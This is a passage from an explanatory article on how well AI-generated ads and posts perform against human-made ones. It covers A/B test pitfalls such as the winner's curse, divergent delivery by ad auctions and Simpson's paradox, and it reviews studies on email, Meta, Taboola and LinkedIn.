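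People wrote ten of the versions. For the other 40, a language model wrote five alternatives to a human text, and a prediction model trained on the same advertiser's past experiments ranked them. The language model then used the ranking to identify what the better texts had in common and wrote five more. The researchers took the top-ranked text from each of many such runs, and people reviewed the candidates before launch. In a separate check with a second prediction model, one round of revision worked best, and further rounds made the texts worse for much the same reason that AdLlama's ads had deteriorated.

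The email went to 5.1 million people in three batches. In the first batch, every version had an equal share. After that, the researchers used Thompson sampling, a rule that gives each version a share equal to its current probability of being the best. If version A has a 60% chance of being the best, B 30% and C 10%, the next batch goes out in those proportions. Poor versions soon go to very few people, while a promising version with few results still gets a chance. In a simulation based on the test, the main benefit was that fewer people received a weak email during testing. With 100,000 messages, equal shares found a winner just as reliably but sent a weak email to far more people.

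The six most successful versions were all AI-refined, and the best of them got 45.1% more opens than the best human-written one. Tests of a push notification with 13 versions and another email with 32 gave similar leads of 46.7% and 36.2%. For the first email, however, the version that the prediction model had ranked first finished 43rd, below the average human text, and the winner had been ranked 19th. None of the model's top ten beat the best human version, but its top thirty included five of the six that did.

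At most half of the 40 AI texts beat the human average, since only 22 of all 50 versions did and at least two of those were human-written. The AI side also had 40 chances to produce an outstanding email, while the human side had ten. Even if the same writer had produced all 50 texts, the best of the 40 would usually have beaten the best of the ten. This is a real advantage of cheap writing, since a company can send only its best email and discard the rest. But a copywriter with time for 40 drafts would have some of the same advantage.

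### Why a winner's lead is too high

The more versions of an ad a company tests, the more likely it is that the winner did well partly by chance. Suppose the backpack company tests ten equally good ads, each with a true click-through rate of 1%, and shows each one 10,000 times. Each should get about 100 clicks, but chance moves the count up or down by around 10, and the ad with the most clicks will get about 115 on average. That 15% advantage is due to chance, so the ad should get only about 100 clicks if the company shows it another 10,000 times.

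The table shows how far the winner's measured rate exceeds its true rate, on average, when all the ads are equally good.

| Impressions per ad | Best of 2 ads | Best of 10 ads | Best of 50 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 15% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2% |

Some ads are better than others, and the winner of a test is usually one of the better ones. Its measured lead is still too high on average, because good luck helps an ad come first. If the true differences between ads are about as large as the differences due to luck, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average will disappear in a second test. Testing the winner again on new people, alongside the baseline, and reporting only the second result corrects this bias.

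Hartmann and colleagues tested seven AI pictures with around 100 clicks each, so the best would beat the average by about 13% or 14% through luck alone. DALL-E 3's lead of about 50% is too big to be explained entirely by luck, but the true lead is probably smaller. In an earlier test on Taboola, in December 2022, they tried thirteen generators, and the best one beat a stock photo by over 20%. This is weak evidence, because the best of thirteen can also come out ahead partly through luck.

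The 45.1% figure from Lee, Samson and colleagues is more reliable. If the three batches were of equal size, about 34,000 people received each version in the first batch. At an ordinary open rate, luck would then inflate the winner's result by only a few per cent. The best human email was also the best of ten, so its result is slightly too high as well.

### From older models to current ones

| Test | Where and when | AI content | Baseline | Who decided which version people got | Sample | Result |
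|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Google display ads, published 2025 | Images from diffusion models | Experts' ads | Google's system | 105,999 impressions | Up to 19% more clicks if AI-made, no clear gain if AI-edited |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Meta banners, early 2024 | Seven generators, one image each | One stock photo | Meta's testing tool | 173,022 impressions | Best image about 50% ahead, all seven together level |
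| Daviet and Nishimura | Instagram, 2024 or earlier | Purpose-built generator guided by clicks | Professional designer | Instagram's system | Nine rounds, then a final comparison | 0.98% against 0.65%, later 3.38% against 3.24% |
| Ju and Aral | X, published 2025 | Ads by a person with GPT-4o | Ads by two people | X's system | 4,932,373 impressions | No difference |
| Kapoor and Kumar | WhatsApp, published 2025 | Personalised video | Personalised image, generic video | Chance, by customer | 21,328 customers | 9.4 and 6.5 points more |
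| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook, early 2024 | Llama 2 trained on clicks | Llama 2 trained to imitate | Chance, by advertiser | 34,849 advertisers | 6.7% higher click-through rate |
| Lee, Samson and colleagues | Email, published 2026 | 40 AI-refined texts | Ten human texts | Chance, by recipient, with equal shares at first | 5.1 million recipients | Best AI text 45.1% ahead on opens |

AI content that had not been improved using click data ranged from performing as well as professional work to performing about 20% better. The leads of 45% and more came from the best of several versions or from systems that had learned from click data. These results suggest that AI ads can match professional ones on clicks, and that much of the extra gain comes from making many versions and testing them. But seven tests, each with its own product and baseline, are a weak basis for an average. Netzer, a marketing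 researcher, describes individual A/B tests as snapshots of specific contexts.

*Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) includes a live test of health ads that was added in spring 2020, years before ChatGPT. Ads that a model wrote from scratch got 28% fewer clicks than human-written ads, while human-written ads that a model rephrased got 32% more. The test covered only 20 ads, and both results were barely statistically significant. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for images, where AI-created ones did better than AI-edited ones. Which approach works better apparently depends on the medium and the state of the technology.

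The finding that AI-edited images failed may well be out of date. The researchers attributed the failure to a lack of realism, and newer image models are much better at changing a background without spoiling the rest of the picture. The early 2024 ranking of generators doesn't help anyone choose one now. It is harder to tell whether AdLlama's 6.7% gain would hold for a current model. Such a model might already write ads so good that training on clicks adds little, or it might learn more from the same clicks than Llama 2 could.

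Better models should raise the quality of the average AI ad, but they won't necessarily widen its lead over human-made ads, because designers use the same image generators. A style that stood out in someone's feed in 2024 may also be everywhere by now. Even with better models, the top ad in a test may win partly by luck, which makes its measured result too high. This problem grows if companies use cheaper generation to test 500 versions instead of five.

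## How ad targeting distorts comparisons between ads

When the backpack company runs an AI-made ad and a human-made ad on Facebook or Google, the platform chooses an audience for each ad separately. If the AI-made ad gets more clicks, it may be the better ad, or it may have reached people who click on ads more often. A larger test reduces random error but does not remove this difference in audience.

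### How an auction picks the audience

Each time there is room for an ad in a user's feed, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach someone like them. The highest bid doesn't always win. Meta combines the bid with the ad's relevance, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). Relevance is mainly a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, but it also includes the ad's quality. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking based on bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

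A simplified auction multiplies each ad's bid by the predicted chance of a click. If the company bids $1 per click and the system predicts a 3% chance that Hannah will click, its ad is worth 3 cents. It loses to a rival that bids 50 cents but has a predicted 8% chance of a click, because the rival's ad is worth 4 cents.

The prediction depends partly on what the ad looks like. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports that changing only an ad's picture changed who Facebook showed it to. This happened from the start of the run, even with pictures that people couldn't tell apart, so Facebook's software was probably sorting the pictures itself rather than learning from viewers' clicks. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues found that Facebook showed an ad picturing a Black person to more Black users, and showed pictures of children more to women. AI images may be especially prone to this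 because, as Exner and colleagues found, they tend to differ from photographs in their colours and faces.

During an A/B test, Meta assigns users to groups at random but still uses auctions to choose which ads they see. It assigns the groups by combining each user's ID with a random number and scrambling the result. Suppose Hannah lands in the group for the AI-made ad. If the human-made ad wins an auction for her, Meta withholds it and shows the next best ad. But she sees the AI-made ad only if it wins an auction for her. The viewers of each ad are therefore the members of its group for whom it won an auction. When the two ads end up with different kinds of viewers, this is called divergent delivery.

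### How the worse ad can win

Suppose 100,000 people are eligible to see each backpack ad, and 20,000 in each group click on ads readily. These eager users click on the human-made ad 4% of the time and the AI-made ad 3% of the time. The other users click on the human-made ad 1% of the time and the AI-made ad 0.5% of the time. The human-made ad has the higher click rate among both kinds of users.

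At $1 per click, the human-made ad is worth 4 cents in an auction for an eager user and 1 cent in one for any other user. The AI-made ad is worth 3 cents for an eager user and half a cent for any other. If the best rival ad is usually worth 2 cents for eager users and 0.8 cents for other users, the human-made ad wins both kinds of auction. The AI-made ad wins the auctions for eager users but loses most of the others, say 15 out of 16.

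| | Human-made ad | AI-made ad |
|---|---|---|
| Eager users who see it | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Clicks from eager users | 800 | 600 |
| Other users who see it | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Clicks from other users | 800 | 25 |
| Eager users as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Click-through rate | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The AI-made ad comes out well ahead. If each ad had reached an equal mix of eager and reluctant users, the human-made ad would have had a click-through rate of 2.5% and the AI-made ad 1.75%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the AI-made ad is too weak to win many auctions for reluctant users, who would lower its click-through rate. The company can't see this in its results, because Meta breaks them down by age and gender but not by how eager users are.

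Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give a general model of the problem. It separates the ad a user is eligible for, which chance decides, from whether the platform goes on to show it. The second step depends on the user's type, which stands for everything the platform knows about a person and the advertiser doesn't. For each type and each ad, Φ is the probability that the platform shows the ad to an eligible user of that type. With two types and two ads, the amount of divergent delivery is

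ρ = (Φ(eager, AI) / Φ(other, AI)) / (Φ(eager, human) / Φ(other, human)).

In the backpack example, the platform shows the human-made ad to everyone, but it shows the AI-made ad to every eligible eager user and only one in 16 of the others, so ρ is 16. When ρ is 1, both ads reach the same mix of people, and the comparison is fair, but only for the kind of people who saw the ads. That mix may differ from the audience the company had in mind, for instance if eager users are overrepresented among the viewers of both ads.

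Braun and Schwartz simulated tests with many combinations of users and targeting. Targeting did not distort the results when all users responded alike. It distorted them most when one type of user responded much more than the other and the two types also preferred different ads. An ad that does better with both types can still lose the test if the ads are close in quality, the types differ a lot in how readily they respond, and the weaker ad reaches more of the responsive type. AI-made and human-made ads are often close in quality, so comparisons between them are at risk of this error.

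Braun and Schwartz say that running a test can make a reversal more likely. In an ordinary campaign, the delivery system may soon stop showing a weak ad, but in a test it has to keep showing the ad to somebody. It gets the most clicks by picking the most responsive people.

### Recruitment ads in Detroit

Braun and Schwartz became interested in the problem after one of their own tests went wrong. In the summer of 2018, they were helping the City of Detroit find out which messages would persuade people to apply for city jobs. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Twelve of the ads combined three jobs with two headlines and two styles of text, and the other two promoted local non-profits. Over three weeks, Facebook showed the ads 533,161 times to 96,150 people, 50.2% of whom were women.

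The share of women in the audience differed from ad to ad. It was 52.2% for ads about a job in the domestic violence unit, which pictured mostly women; 49.7% for data analyst ads, which pictured a woman; and 47.4% for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Emotional text reached slightly more women than rational text did. The gap was widest between the two non-profit ads. The audience was 57.0% women for the ad showing children in a classroom and 50.8% for the ad showing children on a sports field with male coaches.

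Gaps of this size would distort the comparison only slightly by themselves. Even if women clicked twice as often as men, the difference between 52.2% and 47.4% would change the click-through rate by only about 3%, and an analyst could correct for it by reweighting the results. Braun and Schwartz are more worried about the characteristics that Facebook uses but doesn't report. The Detroit test shows that Facebook delivered the ads to different kinds of people during a supposedly randomised test, but an outsider can't tell from it how much those people differed in the unreported characteristics.

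### What Meta's records show

Burtch and colleagues could examine the hidden characteristics because four of the five work for Meta. Moakler, Zhang and Hill are regular employees who own stock in the company, and Burtch, a professor at Boston University, works there eight hours a week. The fifth, Gordon, has positions at Northwestern University and Amazon.

They compared the people in different groups of the same test on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary facts such as age, gender and number of friends. The other 72 were numbers from the internal user profiles Meta uses to rank ads. They did this for both A/B tests and holdout tests, which Meta calls Lift tests. A holdout test compares people eligible to see a campaign with a random group that Meta prevents from seeing it.

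To put all 86 characteristics on one scale, the researchers divided the difference between the two group averages by the characteristic's standard deviation. They treated a result above 0.2, in either direction, as a meaningful difference. For gender, a result of 0.2 is roughly the difference between an audience with 45% women and one with 55%. In tests from spring 2025, 0.16% of the differences exceeded this threshold across 3,204 Lift tests, compared with 22% across 181,890 A/B tests.

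The 0.2 threshold is fairly lenient. Burtch and colleagues note that it comes from a very different field of research and may not suit advertising, and that some statisticians prefer 0.1. The gap between Detroit's patrol and domestic violence ads is about 0.1, so it would have passed. A difference that just reaches 0.2 can matter a great deal if the characteristic affects how often people click. If 45% of one audience and 55% of another are eager users, two copies of the same human-made backpack ad will have click-through rates of 2.35% and 2.65%, a relative gap of 13%. That isn't far from the lead of up to 19% that Lee and colleagues found for AI-made cosmetics ads on Google.

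In other ways, the 22% figure makes A/B tests look worse than they are. Advertisers often use these tests to compare different audiences or budgets, so the groups are bound to differ. Some tests were also very small, because Burtch and colleagues used a 10% sample of impressions and kept any test with at least 30 sampled impressions per ad. At that size, more than 40% of the differences would exceed 0.2 by chance alone. A second measure, the share of differences that are statistically significant, accounts for chance. It should be about 5% if the groups differ only by chance, and it was 5% in the Lift tests but 25% in the A/B tests. The imbalance in the A/B tests is therefore real, even if the 22% figure overstates it.

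Burtch and colleagues then kept only the 46,912 A/B tests in which both ads had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding. In these tests, the imbalance depended mainly on the goal, which sets what Meta's system optimizes for.

| Goal of the campaign | A/B tests | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
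| Traffic | 16,035 | 28.8% |

An awareness campaign shows the ad to as many people as possible, whatever they are likely to do next, so the system is less selective. For other goals, it targets the people most likely to act, who may differ from ad to ad. Part of the contrast may again be due to chance, since the average awareness test had about five times as many impressions as the average conversion test, and chance imbalances tend to be larger in smaller tests. But awareness tests also had fewer statistically significant differences (18% compared with 32%), even though larger tests detect small differences more easily. An advertiser who wants website visits would normally choose the traffic goal, which had the most imbalance.

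### Why a holdout for each ad is not enough

In a Lift test, the auctions run as usual for everyone. When the ad wins an auction for somebody in the holdout group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up instead. The people who see the ad and the people in the holdout group who would have seen it were therefore selected in the same way. Because the two groups are so well balanced, a company might run a Lift test for each ad and compare the results.

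Each ad can be compared with its own holdout group, but not with the other ad. Each holdout group matches the kind of people who see its ad, and the AI-made and human-made ads may reach different kinds of people.

Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with two imaginary types of user, Poets and Quants, and two ads, Words and Numbers. The table shows lifts, the number of percentage points each ad adds to the response rate compared with not seeing it.

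| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants as a share of those targeted | 42% | 74% |
| Lift found by a holdout test | 20 | 24 |
| Lift if 57% of those targeted were Quants for both ads | 23 | 20 |

Words is the better ad for both Poets and Quants. Each holdout test correctly measures its ad's effect on the people the ad reached, but comparing the two results still makes Numbers look better, because Numbers reached more of the responsive Quants. Here ρ is only about 4, so a reversal can occur with less lopsided targeting than in the backpack example. In the Detroit test, every ad had a holdout group, but Facebook still sent the ads to different mixes of men and women.

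A company can use such tests to check whether each ad brings in sales that would not have happened otherwise, but not to determine which picture is more persuasive.

### Whether these tests count as experiments

Academic researchers have used A/B tests on ad platforms for years, often to test theories about how consumers think. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 such published studies in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*. Most of the studies wrongly presented the test as a randomised experiment and described its findings as causal, and these errors had not become much rarer over time. Boegershausen and colleagues call such tests "online platform studies" to avoid the word "experiment".

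In UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025), Hardisty, one of the four researchers, warns that an ad may get a very high click-through rate because Facebook was good at finding the small group of people who love it. An advertiser that redesigns its whole campaign to match that ad may put off everyone else.

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to a 2023 study by Biswas, Abell and Chacko, which compared ads with curved and sharp-angled shapes on Google. Biswas and colleagues acknowledged that Google didn't assign the ads at random but still called the study a field experiment. The study was meant to split impressions evenly, but the curved ads got 65,495 and the sharp-angled ads 83,331. Kohavi and colleagues put the probability of such an uneven split occurring by chance at about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰. Something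 other than chance clearly affected the split, though the counts don't show which ad benefited. Even with equal counts, the two ads could have reached very different people.

On its own website, a company can avoid the auction and randomly assign each visitor a version. Kohavi and colleagues compared square and rounded buttons this way on three sites, each with 1.9 to 2.8 million users. Click-through rates were 0.16% to 0.73% higher with rounded buttons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Biswas and colleagues had reported a 55% rise from a properly randomised website test with 919 visits. Random assignment therefore removes the targeting problem, but a small test can still give a very inaccurate estimate.

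Burtch and colleagues agree that an ordinary A/B test mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience, but they consider this a purpose of the tool rather than a flaw. If the backpack company later runs the winning ad on Facebook, Meta's system will pick the audience again, so a test that includes the system's choices predicts future results better than one that leaves them out. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) likewise advises advertisers to keep using these tests to choose ads for the same platform and settings, but not to draw general lessons about ad content from them.

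That defence is sound as long as advertisers stay within those limits, but some don't. The analytics team of a Fortune 500 company told Braun and Schwartz that it tests ads online and then applies the results to television, which doesn't use Facebook's delivery system. Even on Facebook, the system may change between the test and the campaign. Anyone who asks whether AI-made ads are better than human-made ones wants to compare the ads themselves, apart from the effects of targeting.

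Researchers disagree about whether careful settings can separate an ad's effect from its audience's. Braun and Schwartz argue that advertisers can't switch divergent delivery off. Burtch and colleagues reply that advertisers can at least reduce it. They recommend an awareness campaign set to reach as many different people as possible, with identical budgets, bids, schedules and target audiences for all the ads. They also recommend choosing by hand where the ads appear, because otherwise Meta might put one ad mostly on Instagram and the other mostly on Facebook.

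Tests like this are rare. Only three of the 181,890 A/B tests compared single still images in awareness campaigns with matching settings and about one impression per person. None of the audience differences in those three tests exceeded 0.2. A search of two more years of records found another 17 tests, in which about 3% of the differences exceeded 0.2. The ads' click-through rates differed significantly in eight of the 17, so the audiences weren't balanced just because the ads were interchangeable. Burtch also used the recommended settings to test five ads with more than 1.8 million impressions, and a sample of those impressions showed no difference above 0.2.

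That makes 21 tests in all, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Burtch and colleagues warn that no settings guarantee balance. Advertisers can check only age and gender, and the researchers suggest distrusting a test if any difference in these is more than 1.5 times its standard error. Passing this check doesn't prove that the hidden characteristics are balanced. In UBC Sauder's *When Are A/B Tests Experiments?* (February 2026), Hardisty still maintained that A/B tests on platforms such as Google and Facebook aren't true experiments.

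The strict settings also change who sees the ads in the test. A reach campaign shows the backpack ads to a broad public, whereas a campaign for clicks or sales shows them mainly to likely buyers. If likely buyers care more about realistic pictures than other people do, the AI-made ad could do better in the strict test and still be the wrong choice for a campaign for clicks or sales.

### A test that reached almost everyone

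Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, went further than the recommended settings. They tested whether the comments under a Facebook post change how later readers respond to it. Between 26 March and 13 April 2025, they paid to show about a million Americans a post on environmental justice, made with the racial justice organisation Color of Change. Some people could open a comment section with two supportive comments, others could open one with two opposing comments or one of each, and the rest saw the post without comments.

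Donati and Song gave all versions the same budget and start time, and ran the campaign for reach, with a planned limit of one impression per person. They bought enough advertising to reach nearly everybody in the areas they had chosen. If everyone who is eligible for an ad sees it, the delivery system can't select who sees it, so the random draw determines who sees which version. They ran a separate test in each of 18 groups of ZIP codes, for a total of 72 ads at about $150 each. By their most cautious estimate, they reached over 95% of the potential audience. The average person saw the ad 1.12 times, so the limit held fairly well.

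A program hid new comments as soon as people posted them, so that they couldn't influence later users. Men made up 52.2% to 52.5% of each version's audience, and the four versions were also closely matched on age, cost and number of people reached. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the click-through rate by 0.034 percentage points, or 15%, and raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43%. Supportive comments made little difference.

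To collect real comments for this test, Donati and Song first ran posts in a campaign aimed at engagement. It reached about 135,000 people and drew 12,000 reactions, or roughly nine for every 100 people. In the later reach campaign, reactions, comments and shares together came to about two for every 10,000 people. The campaigns differed in areas and topics, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of audience can matter far more than most changes to an ad. Donati and Song didn't treat differences between posts in the earlier campaign as effects of their content, even though they had used Meta's A/B tool there too.

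Audiences would be harder to balance in a test of AI images against photographs than in Donati and Song's test, which used the same picture and text throughout. That gave Meta's software little basis for predicting that different versions would suit different people. An AI image and a photograph look different, so the software can direct them to different people before anyone has clicked. Reaching nearly everyone in the audience should still help, because it leaves the software less room to choose who sees which image. But this requires an audience small enough for the budget to cover, and Donati and Song could confirm the balance only for age and gender.

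## What existing ads and social-media posts can show

Millions of AI-made ads and posts are already online next to human-made ones, many with a count of clicks or likes. Researchers can analyse them without buying advertising, and can cover thousands of products at once instead of one. But they can't control where AI was used, and often they don't know which items AI made.

People choose where to use AI, and their choices can make AI-made and human-made content perform differently for reasons unrelated to the content. Researchers call this selection. Suppose the backpack company hires a photographer for its bestseller and uses AI to make pictures of the bags that hardly sell. The AI ads will get fewer clicks even if the pictures are just as good. If the company tries AI on its bestseller first, the AI ads will get more clicks.

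### Sibling ads on Taboola

Exner and colleagues had to deal with selection in their study of Taboola, which places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. On 12 July 2023, Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that makes ad images from a written description. The researchers obtained daily figures for 305,121 ads that ran between 3 June and 15 August and received more than 16.4 billion impressions. They could identify the images made with the tool from Taboola's records.

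Only 6.25% of the advertisers used the tool by mid-August. They may have differed from the rest in skill, budget or product, so comparing all AI images with all other images would have provided little evidence about the effect of AI. The researchers instead compared "sibling ads", which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign and which led to the same web page. They kept only groups with at least one AI image and one human-made image. They also stopped counting clicks for a group once any of its ads stopped running, because advertisers tend to keep successful ads running longer. The final sample had 4,633 ads in 1,186 groups, from 202 advertisers. A typical group had four ads, one of them with an AI image.

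The AI images in these groups got a total of 885,434 clicks on 117 million impressions, a click-through rate of 0.76%. The human-made images got 1,639,340 clicks on 253 million impressions, a rate of 0.65%. The rate for AI images was 17% higher.

The lead disappears when each ad is compared only with its siblings. The estimated difference in log odds is then −0.073, with a standard error of 0.069. At such low click rates, this means AI images got about 7% fewer clicks than their siblings, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. The two kinds of image may well be equally good, but the data are also consistent with a sizeable loss of clicks for AI images.

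### How the lead disappears

Both results come from the same 4,633 ads. They differ because AI images got more of their impressions in campaigns or on days when every ad did well. Click rates vary far more between campaigns than between sibling ads. In a 2026 presentation, Exner and colleagues showed one pair of siblings with click rates of 1.30% and 1.41%, and another with rates of 0.46% and 0.53%.

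In the invented figures below, the backpack company runs a clearance sale, which attracts many clicks, and a campaign for a new full-price bag, which attracts few.

| | AI images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance sale: impressions | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Clearance sale: clicks | 6,300 | 3,000 |
| Clearance sale: click-through rate | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| New bag: impressions | 300,000 | 700,000 |
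| New bag: clicks | 1,350 | 3,500 |
| New bag: click-through rate | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| Both campaigns: click-through rate | 0.77% | 0.65% |

The AI images do 10% worse in each campaign but 18% better overall, because most of their viewers saw them in the clearance sale. This is Simpson's paradox again, caused by the mix of campaigns instead of the mix of viewers.

News coverage has given the pooled rates more prominence than they deserve. Taboola's press release, *New Study* (2026), calls the AI rate "slightly higher" and then adds that the two kinds of ad performed comparably under the tightest statistical controls. The trade site PPC Land repeated both rates. The controls removed the entire lead, which came from comparing different campaigns, but a reader could easily conclude that AI ads get 17% more clicks and that the controls only make this result a little less certain. The pooled gap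 is also highly statistically significant, but only because the test treats 370 million impressions as independent evidence, even though just 202 advertisers decided where to use AI.

The sibling comparison does not remove every outside influence on performance, so BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* goes too far in crediting it with "eliminating external performance variables". Taboola's system still chose who saw each ad, so divergent delivery could affect the result, although Exner and colleagues point out that Taboola knows less about its users than Meta does. They also report that AI and human-made images had similar exposure, but they estimate that AI images got about 27% fewer impressions per day, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

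Selection can also bias comparisons within a group. An advertiser might use her best idea for the photograph and fill the remaining slots with generated pictures, or she might generate twenty pictures and keep the best. The average also hides differences between advertisers. Small and inexperienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones. Advertisers who buy clicks to show those visitors more ads got lower click-through rates with AI images, perhaps because they had already refined their human-made ads through constant testing.

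### AI images that pass for human work

The same study is the main source for the popular advice that AI ads work as long as they don't look like AI. Five online workers rated each of the 1,751 images in the sibling groups, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). AI images averaged 0.49 and human-made images 0.38, so the raters could tell them apart only a little better than by guessing.

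The researchers then let the effect of an AI image depend on this score. Compared with a human-made sibling that looks equally artificial, an AI image has an advantage, in log odds, of

0.287 − 0.518 × score.

An AI image that everyone takes for human work (a score of 0) gets about 33% more clicks. The advantage falls to 17% at a score of 0.25 and disappears near 0.55. An image that everyone recognises as AI (a score of 1) gets about 21% fewer clicks. The average AI image scores 0.49, close to the break-even point, which fits the finding of no overall difference.

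These numbers show a correlation. The researchers didn't randomly assign which images would look artificial, and the ones that do differ from the rest in many other ways. A hand with six fingers, for example, makes a picture look AI-generated but also unpleasant, so a reader might scroll past it without thinking about who made it. The researchers adjusted for features such as colour, sharpness and the size of faces, but those features don't capture everything that makes a picture look wrong. The raters were also paid to think about where the images came from, unlike people reading the news. BestMediaInfo nonetheless describes the relationship as causal, reporting that perception, not origin, is "driving performance".

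The advice on how to make an image look human is even less reliable, because two versions of the paper give opposite results for aesthetic images. In the January 2025 version, which the figures above come from, people tended to take more aesthetic images for human work. In a later version, which Exner and colleagues summarised in February 2026, people tended to take them for AI work. The later version adds a fifth author, Ziqian Ding, but has the same 4,633 ads and the same main finding. In both versions, larger faces make an image look human and intense colours make it look like AI.

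The researchers also used two 2024 versions of Stable Diffusion, the model behind Taboola's tool, to remake 48 of the images. The new images looked less artificial on average, though their scores still ranged from about 0.28 to 0.76. Current generators are much better still. AI images should therefore do better today than in 2023 if an artificial look puts people off, but also if the problem was clumsy pictures, so an improvement wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

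The study provides weaker evidence about purchases. In campaigns aimed at sales, Exner and colleagues compared conversion rates among people who had clicked and found no significant difference between AI and human-made images (estimate 0.165, standard error 0.110). Whether an image looked AI-generated made no significant difference either. They conclude that AI images can raise clicks without sacrificing conversions, but the confidence interval runs from about 5% fewer conversions per click to 46% more, so a small loss or a large gain is possible. The two kinds of image may also have attracted clicks from different people.

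### Counting likes and comments

Researchers rarely get data on ordinary social-media posts from the platform's own records. They collect public posts, decide which ones are AI-generated, and count the likes and comments on each. They usually decide with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a text or image is AI-generated.

Then they have to deal with selection. A famous climber who writes her own posts may get 2,000 likes on each, while a small outdoor shop that generates all of its posts gets 20. Comparing the two reveals how famous the climber is. The usual remedy is a regression with account fixed effects, which compares each post only with other posts from the same account. In simplified form:

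log(1 + likes + comments) = β × AI + usual level of the account + effect of the date + everything else.

The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating the result, and adding 1 allows for posts that got no response. β is the estimated difference between AI and human-made posts. An account that uses AI for all or none of its posts contributes nothing to β, because it doesn't have both kinds of post to compare.

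Fixed effects remove whatever stays the same about an account, but not the reasons for using AI on some posts and not others. If the outdoor shop's owner writes about her own climbing trips and uses AI for the posts announcing discounts, β will partly measure how much people like discounts.

Likes and comments are also a poor stand-in for sales. Public posts usually don't show how many people saw them, so 50 likes could have come from 100 viewers or 10,000. Comment totals include angry comments as well as enthusiastic ones. Some posts ask for comments, for instance by promising a free guide to anyone who types "TRUST", and people who want the guide may have no interest in what the author sells.

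Total engagement can hide what kind of attention a post gets. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 posts on X whose pictures or videos users had flagged as misleading. AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of the image posts as among all of them. Their popularity came more from likes than from replies and reposts, which suggests that people enjoyed them but had little to say about them. The sample can't show how popular AI images are in general, because posts that nobody notices never get flagged.

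### A million LinkedIn posts

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, studied 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on LinkedIn, a social network where many professionals promote themselves or their companies. They scored every post with EditLens, a detector that rates from 0 to 1 how heavily AI has written or edited a text. The average score was 0.50.

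Their results depend on which posts they compare.

| Comparison | Change in reactions and comments for a score 0.1 higher |
|---|---|
| All posts, no adjustment | −1.2% |
| All posts, adjusted for followers and date | +0.9% |
| Posts by the same author, adjusted for followers and date | +1.5% |
| Posts by the same author, also adjusted for length, links, hashtags, sentiment and topic | about 0 |

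Wu and colleagues treat the third row as their main result. It is based on 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors, excluding authors with only one post. The effect is small. A post at the 75th percentile for AI writing scores about 0.18 higher than one near the 25th, which would mean less than 3% more engagement, or about two more reactions and comments on a typical post with 76.

The choice between the third and fourth rows depends on why AI-assisted posts are longer. Length accounts for about 60% of the association between AI scores and engagement, and links for another 34%. If AI turns the same idea into a longer post, and readers respond to the length, the extra engagement is an effect of AI and adjusting for length wrongly removes it. But an author may use AI to write a long career story one day and share a news article with a short comment of her own the next. She would have included the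 link with or without AI, and posts with links get about 17% less engagement. In that case, the difference in the third row comes from her choice of topic rather than from AI.

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. They split each author's posting history at its midpoint and compared the two halves, after removing changes that affected all of LinkedIn.

| Change in the author's average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Words per post | Number of posts |
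|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +6.8% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | +1.3% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | −4.1% | +4.5% |

The pattern is consistent with AI increasing engagement, and some of it remains after adjusting for length, sentiment and number of posts. But someone looking for a new job may start to post more often, put more effort into each post and use AI in the same month, and her engagement could rise because of the effort. The researchers say that their work is correlational and give a similar example of authors who use AI more when they care about going viral. They also conclude that authors have an incentive to adopt AI, but that is true only if AI causes the gain, which a correlation doesn't establish.

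It is also unclear how much of the score reflects AI use. The researchers ran EditLens on 109,355 posts from before ChatGPT's release. These averaged 0.39, not far below the 0.50 of recent posts. EditLens classified only 41.9% of the older posts as human-written and put 6.56% in its highest class, "AI-generated". The score also seems to depend on language. Brazilian authors averaged 0.589 across all their posts, few of which were in English, but those who posted in English averaged only 0.483 on their English posts. So when an author's higher-scoring posts do better, this may be partly because they are written in a more polished style, with or without AI.

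### A ban on AI food pictures

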